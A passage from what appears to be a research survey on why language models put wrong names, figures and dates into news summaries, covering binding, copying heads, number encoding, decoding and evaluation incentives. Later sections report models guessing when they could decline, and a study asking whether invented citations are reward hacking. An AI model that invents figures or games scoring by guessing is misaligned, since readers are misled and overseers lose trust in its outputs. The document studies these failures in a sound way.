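Swapping one set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. This is about as direct as causal evidence gets in this field, though the texts were artificial and very short. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model tested from two families, and it worked more reliably in the larger ones.

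Feng and Steinhardt also varied how different the two tags were. When the tags were nearly identical, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as choosing between the two countries at random. The model still had both countries but could not match them to the right people. In a news summary, the same failure would attach a real figure from the article to the wrong event. It is unknown whether ordinary articles ever lead to such similar tags, but two events with the same place, cause and vocabulary seem most likely to.

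Shen and colleagues suspected a similar cause for the Syrian example. They believe that BART fails to keep names aligned with the sentences they come from, so they added a training goal that rewarded it for representing each name as more similar to its own sentences than to sentences about other names. Together with a similar goal for pronouns, this considerably reduced misused names in a human evaluation. The result fits their explanation, although extra training can also help for other reasons.

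### An article with two death tolls

Suppose an article says that a volcano's eruption on Sunday killed six people and, further down, that its 2014 eruption killed nine. The summary so far reads "The volcano erupted on Sunday, killing", and the next word should be "six".

To keep the arithmetic short, imagine that a single head does the copying, in proportion to its weights, and that only the two tolls matter. Both are numbers of people killed by this volcano, so on topic they score the same. Only the link to Sunday can separate them. With made-up scores:

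| Scores | Weight on "six" | Weight on "nine" |
|---|---|---|
| The link to Sunday gives "six" 2 extra points | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The link is weaker and gives "six" only 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| The link gives "six" 0.5, but the 2014 sentence is closer to the summary's wording, which gives "nine" 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the summary reports the wrong toll because the attention head lacks a strong enough signal about which eruption is meant. All of the head's weight is still on people killed by the right volcano, which may be why errors of this kind fit their sentences so well.

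*Get To The Point* includes a real example from an article about attacks in Egypt's Sinai. A car bomb killed six people and an attack on an armoured vehicle killed another six on the same Sunday, and the article opened with the total of at least 12. A network without the copying mechanism attributed that total to one attack, writing of "another operation that killed 12".

Word order may matter as well. Most current models process text from left to right, so a token's vector can hold information only about what came before it. In "Sunday's eruption killed six", the vector for "six" can include the day. News stories often put the number first, as in "Six people died in Sunday's eruption". There the vector for "six" can't include the day, and the model has to connect the two less directly.

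### Several similar items

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined that less direct route. They gave nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, lists of statements such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 pairs, and then asked a question such as who loves pie. They found that the models combine three signals:

- **Position:** the answer is in the second statement.
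- **Content:** the answer is whatever goes with "pie".
- **A direct pointer:** the answer is the word "Ann" itself, wherever it is in the text.

All three signals normally lead to the same answer, so it is impossible to tell which one the model used. The researchers therefore ran the model on a second, rearranged text and copied its internal state from just before it answered into the run on the original text. They had rearranged the text so that, after the copy, each signal led to a different name. The model's answer then showed which signal it had followed.

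At the beginning and end of a 20-item list, position almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle, it determined only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items close to that position. The position signal is blurred there, but the other two signals are sharp and usually make up for this. For one small model, a formula that combined all three signals matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a formula that used only an exact position.

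An earlier study, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), also found that models encode the order in which a text mentions things, and that changing this information changes the binding. Feng and Steinhardt moved words to different positions inside the model and saw little change in its answers. These findings can both be true if the tag records the order of mention, for example that something came second, and stays with the word when researchers move it.

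Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the signals disagree on purpose, so their results are causal evidence of how retrieval works but weak evidence of how often it fails. The results suggest that a story listing casualties in a dozen provinces, or results in twenty constituencies, should be harder than one with two death tolls, because models can retrieve two or three items well by position alone. On this account the volcano article is an easy case, but real articles are difficult in other ways. They don't state each toll in a matching clause, and they may refer to the eruption three paragraphs later as "the disaster".

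### Length and position

Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences containing no names between the items and saw little change even when the text was ten times as long. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the content signal weakened, and the position signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first item. They suggest this might explain why language models tend to use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end.

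Few news stories are anywhere near that long. Articles in CNN/DailyMail, which are longer than XSum's, average 781 tokens. Length is therefore unlikely to cause errors in a summary of one ordinary story, but it is a more plausible cause when a model summarises a long official report or dozens of articles together.

A detail's position in the text could also matter, even in short articles. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, moving a country later in the text raised its probability as an answer, regardless of which person it belonged to. News stories usually start with the latest event and put the background later, so a bias like this would favour the 2014 toll over Sunday's. But the bias was slight, and nobody seems to have looked for it in summaries.

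All of this evidence comes from open models, and the newest ones used in these binding experiments date from 2024. Outside researchers can't repeat the interventions on GPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies don't release the weights.

### When a model finds the right passage and still gets it wrong

A model can also lose a detail after finding it. In an early example from the blog post on pointer-generator networks, an article reported that the New Zealand rugby player Francis Saili was joining Munster, an Irish team. A network without the copying mechanism called him Dutch, although its attention was mostly on "Munster" and "Francis" when it produced that word.

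Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *ReDeEP* that when Llama 2 7B makes an unsupported claim, it has usually attended to the right material but lost the information in later processing. They used responses based on supplied documents, including news summaries, in which people had marked the unsupported parts. For each marked part, they found the source passage the model attended to most and asked GPT-4o whether that passage was enough to expose the error. GPT-4o judged that it was in 77.5% of cases.

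That conclusion may be too strong, because the test measured attention to passages rather than words. If both death tolls were in the same passage, attention to that passage would count as correct even if it was on the wrong toll. Some of the 77.5% are probably failures to pick the right item within a passage.

Sun and colleagues also developed two scores. The source score measures how closely the word the model writes matches the parts of the source that a head attends to. The stored-knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the probabilities for the next word, as a rough sign of how much stored knowledge it adds. For 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the source score was higher in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. The stored-knowledge score for the later layers was higher in hallucinated responses. Given one hallucinated and one faithful response, the two scores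 together can identify the hallucinated one between 73% and 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

These are correlations, and a confusing article could produce both the scores and the errors. To test for a causal link, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, made the output of five feed-forward networks ten times stronger. Both changes affected the probability of faithful responses significantly more than the same changes to neighbouring parts of the model. These parts therefore matter, but a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, so a gentler intervention is more informative about everyday errors. Whenever the scores indicated a risk, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses somewhat more truthful, so an imbalance between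 the heads and the networks probably causes some of the errors.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use a simpler signal, which compares a head's attention to the source with its attention to what the model has already written:

lookback ratio = average weight on source tokens ÷ (average weight on source tokens + average weight on the model's own tokens)

If the average weight is 0.001 on a source token and 0.003 on one of the model's own, the ratio is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003), or 0.25. Chuang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the ratios from all of Llama 2 7B's heads, using question-answering examples that GPT-4o had labelled. On news summaries, the classifier ranked a faithful passage above a hallucinated one about 85% of the time when given where each passage began and ended. This fell to 66% when the text was cut into arbitrary eight-token pieces, so the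 signal is not much use for locating a single wrong word.

For some attention heads, faithful text was associated with more attention to the words the model had already written rather than to the source, perhaps because those heads keep the summary consistent with itself.

In a second experiment, Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on the model's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles instead of on question-answering examples. They had the model write eight versions of each short stretch of a new summary and kept the one the classifier rated highest. The share of faithful summaries on XSum articles rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. In one example, the model had added the sum "$100m (£64m)", which was not in the article, under ordinary decoding, and the classifier gave low ratings to versions with unsupported content. Classifiers trained on the model's vectors gave no such gain on XSum, so having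 eight versions to choose from does not explain the improvement by itself. But because the method selects finished text without changing the model's attention, it can't show that too little attention to the article caused the invented sum. Researchers still treat the ratio as a warning sign, and *LEMON* (2026), a study of how to monitor new models through their attention, describes it in detail.

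### Names that start correctly and end wrongly

When a name consists of several tokens, the model has to retrieve each one. Suppose that "Goldsmith" is "Gold" followed by "smith", and that the model has just written "Gold". Let c be the probability that it copies the next piece from the article. Otherwise it follows the general pattern of names in its training text, in which, say, "man" comes next 40% of the time and "smith" 30%:

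P("smith") = c + 0.3 × (1 − c)

P("man") = 0.4 × (1 − c)

| Probability of copying (c) | "Goldsmith" | "Goldman" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A decoder that always picks the most likely token would write "Goldsmith" unless copying failed almost completely, with c below about 0.09. A decoder that samples tokens according to their probabilities would write "Goldman" a fifth of the time when c is 0.5.

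The tests with the hidden sentence about Dolores Park provide the closest evidence that copying can fail partway. Wu and colleagues found that some retrieval heads were active on the whole sentence and others only on a part, such as "eating a sandwich". When they switched off only the strongest heads, the model still retrieved the detail about the sandwich but missed the one about the park. They did not test surnames, but if different heads also copy different parts of a name, a model could copy the beginning and guess the end.

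A model can also copy a name accurately from the article but pick the wrong one. If the article mentions both a Goldsmith and a Goldberg, "smith" and "berg" both follow "Gold", so an attention head that matches only the preceding token can't choose between them. To choose correctly, the model again needs to have linked each name to the right person.

The model can also repeat a wrong ending, because its input includes the summary it has written so far. The next time it mentions the MP, it may copy "Goldman" from its own earlier sentence instead of "Goldsmith" from the article.

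## Why are numbers and dates especially easy to get wrong?

When a model fails to copy a detail from an article, a number is harder to guess than a name. Few common surnames begin with "Gold", so the model may still guess the rest of one correctly. But any digit can follow any other, and "43 homes" fits a sentence about a fire as well as "47 homes" does.

In some kinds of summary, names go wrong more often than numbers. Shen and colleagues counted far more wrong names than wrong numbers in CNN/DailyMail summaries. But if a model fails to carry a number over correctly from the article, the rest of the sentence gives few clues to what it should be.

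### How a number becomes tokens

Developers choose how their models split numbers into tokens. According to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), LLaMA and Google's PaLM gave each digit its own token, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 also uses groups of three digits, counted from the left.

Under that method, 87884 is split into "878" and "84", and the first token stands for 878 hundreds. In 878845, the same token stands for 878 thousands. Its value depends on how many digits follow it, and a model has to write "878" before it writes those digits.

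A comma changes how a number is split. "87,884" becomes "87", a comma and "884", so the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and units. Singh and Strouse found that adding commas greatly improved the arithmetic of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. News stories normally include commas, so most of their large figures are already in the easier form. A model can also copy a number into a summary without using each digit's place value, so this problem probably matters more for calculating than for copying.

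### Why context helps so little

In the "Goldsmith" example, the model copied the next piece with probability c and otherwise followed the general pattern of names, which gave "smith" a 30% chance. A three-digit group has 1,000 possibilities, from 000 to 999. If the general pattern made them all equally likely, it would give the correct group after "87," only a 0.1% chance.

P("884") = c + 0.001 × (1 − c)

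When c is 0.5, "smith" has a probability of 0.65 and "884" only 0.5005. A decoder that samples would write a wrong number almost half the time.

A decoder that always takes the most likely token does much better. The remaining probability is split among so many wrong groups that each gets only 0.0005, so the decoder picks "884", and it would still do so if c were 0.01. The danger is that a wrong value has some special advantage, such as being another number in the article or one the model has often seen.

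News articles contain many numbers that could fit the same place in a summary. For *NumHG*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 27,746 short articles with a number in the headline, averaging 192 words and 13.7 numbers each. One reports that gunmen killed 19 people in one Mexican city and 16 in another, and also mentions 30 gunmen, four wounded, 55 bodies in a mine and more than 60 earlier deaths. Several of these numbers would fit after "Mexico gunmen kill" in a headline.

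### Does the model register the right value?

Perhaps the model never encodes the number correctly. Researchers test this with a probe, a small program they train to read a property from a model's internal vectors. If a probe can recover 47 from the vector for "47", the vector contains the number's value.

One of the tests run in 2022 on eight older, fine-tuned summarisers was to recover percentages between 0 and 99.9 from their encoders, the parts that read the article. The typical error was 11.3 points for a version of PEGASUS trained on CNN/DailyMail, worse than the 9.4 points for random vectors. The tests' poor results suggested that poor encoding contributes to invented quantities.

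The tests did not cover the summaries themselves, however. In the tests, BART's typical error was 5.3 points when trained on XSum and 9.4 points when trained on CNN/DailyMail, but in Shen and colleagues' count, it got numbers wrong far more often on XSum. The version that encoded percentages better seems to have made more mistakes with numbers, so something else, probably the XSum references, mattered more.

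In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) studied two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and noticed that wrong answers to addition problems tend to look like the right answer rather than be close to it in value. If the answer is 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

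Levy and Geva propose that models store each digit separately, as a point on a circle with ten positions:

angle = 36° × digit

Probes that looked for these circles recovered every digit of about nine numbers in ten, while a probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. To find out whether Llama uses the circles, researchers rotated one of them by half a turn, which should change the digit by five and make 375 into 325. This produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% for an earlier method of editing numbers. So the circles affect the output, but they are probably not the only record of the number. If a model can get a single digit wrong in the same way when copying, 833 deaths could become 633.

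Later work found that models encode whole numbers well too. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier probes failed because they had the wrong design. A model's vectors mostly follow repeating waves as numbers grow, but many of those probes were built for vectors that change in a straight line. Probes designed for waves recovered number tokens almost perfectly in most of the open models the team tested. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) then tried this on numbers in ordinary prose, including times, medical measurements and recipes. Their probes were over 90% accurate in most of the layers and models they examined, even on numbers left out of the probes' training.

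Current models therefore usually register the number they read, but they can still output a different one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes small models that fail at a simple counting task. In one case, the model had the correct count internally, but a single feed-forward block responded to the prompt's format and replaced the count with a fixed wrong answer. The analysis used only one prompt for each condition, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

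### A preference for small digits

In many collections of real-world figures, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. This pattern is known as Benford's law, and it gives the probability of first digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In data that follow Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a large collection of training text, most of it from the web. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic and algebra problems, chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral 7B's wrong answers, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small.

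Some of the mistakes were in copying, though the tasks were not summaries. A version of Llama 3.1 had to double the last number in a list that ended 1.81, 8.26, but it used 1.81 instead of 8.26. With a list ending 8.51, 1.05, it correctly used 1.05. Another model changed 14100 to 14110 when restating an equation.

To test whether the preference causes errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1. Across four models and four tasks, this corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers. It also made some correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points. The preference seems to cause some errors, but not many. The researchers did not train models on text with different digit frequencies, and they say they have not established that the training text causes the preference.

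A model that has to guess a figure may be more likely to start it with a 1 or a 2. Real figures often start that way, so the invented figure would be harder to spot.

### Copying a number and working one out

A headline or summary may need a number that does not appear in the article. For NumHG, crowd workers recorded how to get each headline's number from its article.

The dataset then served as the test in NumEval, a competition at the SemEval 2024 workshop in which teams built systems to write such headlines. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales*, later built a system that did slightly better than the competition's most numerically accurate entry. The table gives the share of headlines that need each operation, and how often the later system's number differed from the journalist's:

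| Operation | Example | Share of headlines | Different number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A wedding cost $142 → $142 | 65.0% | 18.9% |
| Turn a word into a figure | "nine" officers → 9 | 17.4% | 27.6% |
| Change the format | 30,000 workers → 30K | 8.3% | 20.2% |
| Round | a salary of $64,728 → $65K | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Subtract | escaped in 1985, caught in 2017 → 32 years | 2.2% | 75.3% |
| Add | nine officers and one state trooper hurt → 10 | 1.7% | 60.5% |
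| Divide | 30,000 workers are 2% of the staff → 1.5 million staff | 0.5% | 92.9% |
| Multiply | 40% of 1.5 million staff → 600,000 | 0.5% | 81.8% |

The last two examples are illustrations based on an article about Walmart, and a small class of other headlines is left out.

Calculating a number is much more error-prone than copying one, but headlines seldom require calculation. About 470 of the system's roughly 1,015 mismatches came from headlines that needed only copying, and about 165 came from the four kinds of arithmetic, so eliminating every arithmetic error would still have left most of the mismatches.

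Checking whether a generated headline's number matches the one in the journalist's headline can miss errors and flag numbers that are correct. In one test article about a tornado, the journalist's headline gave the tornado's rank and a rival system's gave its elevation, so the numbers could differ without either being wrong. Another article said that all 11 residents of an Australian town were under investigation over a man's disappearance, and described three of them as top suspects. BART's headline called all 11 top suspects, but its number counted as correct because it matched. Automatic matching put BART ahead of another model, BRIO, but when five graduate students judged the numbers in 100 headlines from each of five models, BART scored 59% and BRIO 79%.

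This also helps explain why GPT-4o, without any training on the dataset, matched the journalist's number only 21% of the time. Asking it first to list the topic, the people and the numbers, and to explain its reasoning, raised the rate to 33%. GPT-4o can copy "142" or add nine and one, so it probably chose other numbers or left them out.

In sums, deciding what to count is often harder than the arithmetic. To get 10 injured officers, a model has to count a state trooper as a police officer. In another article, one Australian tourist and three Tibetans had died, and a rival system left out the tourist. Percentages also require dividing by the right number. The $64,728 salary belonged to an official in Wisconsin whose previous job had paid $81,500. The $16,772 difference is a pay cut of 20.6%, but dividing it by the new salary instead of the old one gives 25.9%.

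Relative dates are also difficult because the article may not contain the date to count from. The story about the escaped prisoner is dated Monday, June 26, 2017, and says that police arrested him on "Sunday", which was June 25. He had escaped on May 28, 1985, so he had been free for 32 full years. If police had caught him in April 2017, subtracting 1985 from 2017 would still have given 32, but he would have been free for only 31 full years.

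If someone pastes in the same article without its date, "Sunday" could be any Sunday, and a model that writes a calendar date has to guess. The wording can also be ambiguous, since "last Tuesday" in a story published on a Thursday could mean two days earlier or nine. NumHG has no separate category for these conversions, so its results don't measure how often models get them wrong.

### Does better arithmetic solve the problem?

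One reply is that current models are good at arithmetic, though older ones often were not. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) found hallucinations in 31% of answers from real conversations in 2023, and in 60% of answers to maths and number problems. By contrast, Kadlčík and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, got only 0.24% of simple additions and 0.01% of subtractions wrong.

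That weakens two of the explanations, because a model that subtracts correctly must have registered both numbers and is unlikely to fail at 2017 minus 1985. It weakens the others much less. Being good at subtraction doesn't help a model choose which of 14 numbers belongs in the sentence, or supply a missing publication date. The wrong figures that leading models gave when they summarised a research paper in spring 2026 did not come from difficult arithmetic.

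In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) tested whether training on calculation makes summaries more reliable. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, including summaries. They trained another copy on the same kind of material plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. Each copy then summarised 240 financial texts, including 80 excerpts from real company reports. The researchers used a program to check the summaries for sums of money that were not in the original texts.

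It flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of those from the copy trained on financial writing, and 90.8% of those from the copy with the added exercises. A separate copy, trained only on calculation, improved from 0% to 32% on financial calculations, where answers within 1% of the correct value counted as right. Li and Liu conclude that skill with numbers and restraint in using them are different abilities.

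Most of the invented sums of money were not miscalculations. One excerpt included a 142% rise in a company's data centre revenue but no sums of money. The original model repeated the 142%. Both fine-tuned copies reported revenue of $1.3 billion, with growth of 13% in one and 11% in the other. The copy with the added exercises wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, whatever the text was about.

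That copy had also seen 3.5 times as many examples, so the extra training alone might have caused the increase. To check, Li and Liu trained another copy on 3,500 examples of financial writing only. The program flagged 64.6% of its summaries, fewer than for the copy trained on 1,000 such examples, so the amount of training can't explain the increase seen after adding the questions and exercises.

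The size of the effect is less certain. The copy trained on 3,500 writing examples often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left less room for invented sums and made its rate look better than it was. The 26-point gap between the two larger training sets is therefore probably too big. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the calculation exercises from that of the questions and answers.

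The increase came entirely from artificial texts that contained sums of money, where the rate rose from 59% to 95% when the exercises were added. On the 40 real excerpts without sums of money, the rate fell from 90% to 70%. The evidence that calculation training makes invention worse is therefore mixed. It is much clearer that this training didn't undo the damage from the financial writing examples. The exercises taught the model to produce a number when asked, but none of them taught it when to leave a number out.

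## Why does a model supply a value when it could leave one out?

A summary of a volcanic eruption can leave out the death toll and call the eruption deadly, or report only that it happened. GPT-3 did something similar when it wrote that mortgage rates had fallen slightly, without giving a figure. A model that doesn't find the toll in the article could avoid a mistake by writing a vaguer sentence. It often doesn't, partly because of the order in which it writes the words.

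### Committing to a number before choosing it

A model writes "killing at least" before it writes the number. The phrase is easy to predict because disaster reports routinely use it, whatever the death toll. Almost nothing but a number fits after it, even if the model has no strong preference for any particular number.

In this made-up example, each phrase counts as a single step to keep the arithmetic short. After "The volcano erupted on Sunday," the model gives "killing at least" a probability of 0.6 and "forcing villagers to flee" 0.4. After "killing at least", the most likely number is "six", at 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 is spread across dozens of other numbers.

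- A decoder that samples writes a toll 60% of the time. Even if "six" is correct, four out of five of those tolls will be wrong.
- A decoder that always takes the likeliest option writes "killing at least", because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then "six".
- Beam search compares the longer versions. "Killing at least six" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the version about the villagers wins with 0.4.

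Beam search doesn't always prevent the guess. If the model has learned from its training examples to report death tolls, "killing at least" might have a probability of 0.9. The version with "six" then has a probability of 0.18, and the version about the villagers 0.10. The summary therefore gives a toll of six, although "six" had only a one-in-five chance of following those words, and readers can't tell this from the sentence.

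Jack Lam's first name was a different case, because having many possible names made the model less likely to add one. Once the model has written "killing at least", a number has to follow, so having many possible tolls can no longer make it leave the number out.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) warns against blaming errors on writing one word at a time. A chain of next-word probabilities can represent any set of probabilities for whole sentences, so writing this way is not in itself a fault. The paper argues that the errors come from fitting a model to its training text, which reasonably explains why several tolls have substantial probabilities. But writing one word at a time still matters in practice, because in the first example the same probabilities produce a toll with one decoder and no toll with another.

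### Uncertainty and the first wrong word

Researchers measure how widely a model spreads its probability with entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum is over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability. It is about 2.30 for ten equally likely numbers, and about 0.54 if one of the ten has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally.

If high entropy means that a model is guessing, words written at high entropy should be wrong more often. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, tested this on image captions and sentences describing tables, though not on summaries. For each of four captioning models, they checked whether about 400 verbs were correct, for example whether a man in a picture was eating. Between 0% and 3% of the verbs were wrong when entropy was 0.8 or less, compared with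 between 22% and 44% when it was above 4.0.

Among sentences describing tables, 99% of those with low average uncertainty were faithful to the table, compared with 79% at medium uncertainty and 41% at high uncertainty. Fluency also fell, from 100% to 46%, so the most uncertain sentences were poor in general and not just unreliable about facts.

Xiao and Wang then changed beam search to penalise uncertainty. They trained five copies of each model and measured how much the copies disagreed, which was a slightly better sign of error than the uncertainty the copies shared. In one captioning model, the strongest penalty on disagreement cut the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture from 5.5% to 3.6%. But the captions mentioned 6,493 objects instead of 7,328, with about 170 fewer false objects and 670 fewer correct ones.

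The table sentences showed the same trade-off. With ordinary beam search, the model wrote that Janet Gaynor won an Academy Award "for his performance in janet gaynor", and the penalty removed those words. In another sentence, a stronger penalty kept an athlete's score of 164 but removed the correct fact that it came at the 2008 Olympics. When Xiao and Wang heavily penalised the uncertainty the copies shared, 28% of one model's captions became generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". A decoder can make a model leave details out, but uncertainty alone only roughly indicates which ones should be removed.

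van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked at news. They measured the entropy of two summarisers at each word of 500 XSum reference summaries in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. In one model, entropy averaged 2.39 at supported tokens and 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported stretch, then fell back to 2.45 for the rest of the stretch. The other model showed the same peak.

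They used this peak to decide when to change the decoding rule:

score = log P(token with article) − λ × log P(token without article)

The rule resembles context-aware decoding, except that it applies the second term only when entropy is above a set threshold of about 3.6. The number λ controls the term's strength. The gains were small at best. One automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for one model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for the other, while a second measure fell for both.

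One example shows a limit of the method. A drunk driver had killed a motorcyclist. Under ordinary decoding, the weaker model wrote that the driver was jailed for four years. Under the new rule, it wrote seven years and added that the crash had "killed a couple", though only one person had died. The article contains the word "couple" because the driver admitted to "a couple of pints", and the rule favours words that the article makes more likely. At least one of the two prison terms must also be wrong. Once a model has written "jailed for", the sentence needs a length of time, so changing the decoding rule at that point can replace the number but can't easily remove it.

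Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, suspect that an article's topic alone can make certain phrases likely. For example, a court story might make a prison term likely even if the article doesn't mention one. Their decoder compares each token's probability given the article with its probability given only the topic, and they report more faithful summaries on XSum.

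Chat models show a similar peak at the first wrong word. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied responses, including summaries, that four open models wrote from supplied documents. The first unsupported token had higher entropy than a supported one nearly 80% of the time. Later tokens in the same stretch had higher entropy than a supported one little more than half the time. Unsupported stretches were typically six to eight tokens long, so most of a wrong phrase looked about as certain as correct text.

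Each wrong token becomes part of the model's input and makes the next one easier to predict. But high entropy can also occur when there are several good ways to say the same thing, so it doesn't prove that the model is guessing. Xiao and Wang point out that a model can also be confidently wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

Before a chatbot learns to follow instructions, it is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a base model will produce falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true.

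They do this by comparing two tasks: writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. One can use any language model for the second task, by labelling a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If no model can tell the true statements from the false ones, then no well-fitted model can reliably write only true ones:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − miscalibration

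The sorting error is the share of wrong labels in a test where half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Miscalibration is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in real text. Training on prediction tends to make this difference small.

If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, nothing favours one date over another, so the model gives all 365 the same probability, just below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore labels every date false and is wrong about the true half of the test. With one right date and 364 wrong ones, its error rate when it supplies a date is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is about the same as picking a date at random.

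A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training set grows. If the model in this example is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with ten billion.

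The result depends on its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It points out that one form of the bound becomes uninformative when the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about those statements' probabilities.

The proof also doesn't show that a finished chatbot must make errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer from a fixed list of facts and otherwise reply "I don't know". Further training could teach a model to do something similar, but often hasn't, which they blame on the way developers test models.

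### When guessing earns more than a blank

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points per question by guessing and none by declining, so always guessing earns it a higher score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score from guessing is

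p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence t, the test should therefore set the penalty at t ÷ (1 − t). For a confidence of 75%, that is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. The expected scores are:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
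| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If a correct answer scores 1 point and a blank scores 0, a model that is 60% sure of a value should give it when a wrong answer loses 1 point and leave it out when a wrong answer loses 3.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a factual question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Over 4,326 questions, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Its score with one point subtracted for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would give GPT-5 a lower score with the safeguard.

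In another run of the test, each question stated the scoring rule. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

When the models did not give the right answer in the same test, GPT-5 guessed instead of declining about 86% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 about half the time, and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always. The test measures recall, not summarising, so a model that rarely guesses on it could still misread an article.

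### Do the rewards cause the guessing?

The incentive to guess is clear, but that doesn't prove it shaped the models people use. In a reinforcement learning experiment by Kang and colleagues, the penalty for declining determined whether the model guessed, which is good evidence that rewards can have this effect. Training on human preferences may create similar pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who compare answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

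Naboulsi (2026) looked for this effect in released models in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*. Naboulsi asked base models and versions with further training 900 questions, with and without a request for citations. The request sharply increased invented citations in the further-trained models but not in the base models overall, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

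However, Naboulsi had predicted that further training would raise invention most on the questions where invention should have been most likely, and it did not. The models may also have supplied citations because they had learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Either way, a request for citations creates a gap to fill, much as the phrase "killing at least" creates a gap for a number. Asking for a summary with all the key figures might do the same, although the experiment did not test that.

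*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument from incentives altogether. It argues that a model must always produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so rewards can change only the style of its output. This describes fairly well a model that has already written "killing at least", when a number is expected next. But "I don't know" is also made of tokens, and Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to write it when it lacked an answer. Leaving a death toll out of a summary is even easier, because the model can end the sentence after "erupted on Sunday".

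### Familiar names and weak brakes

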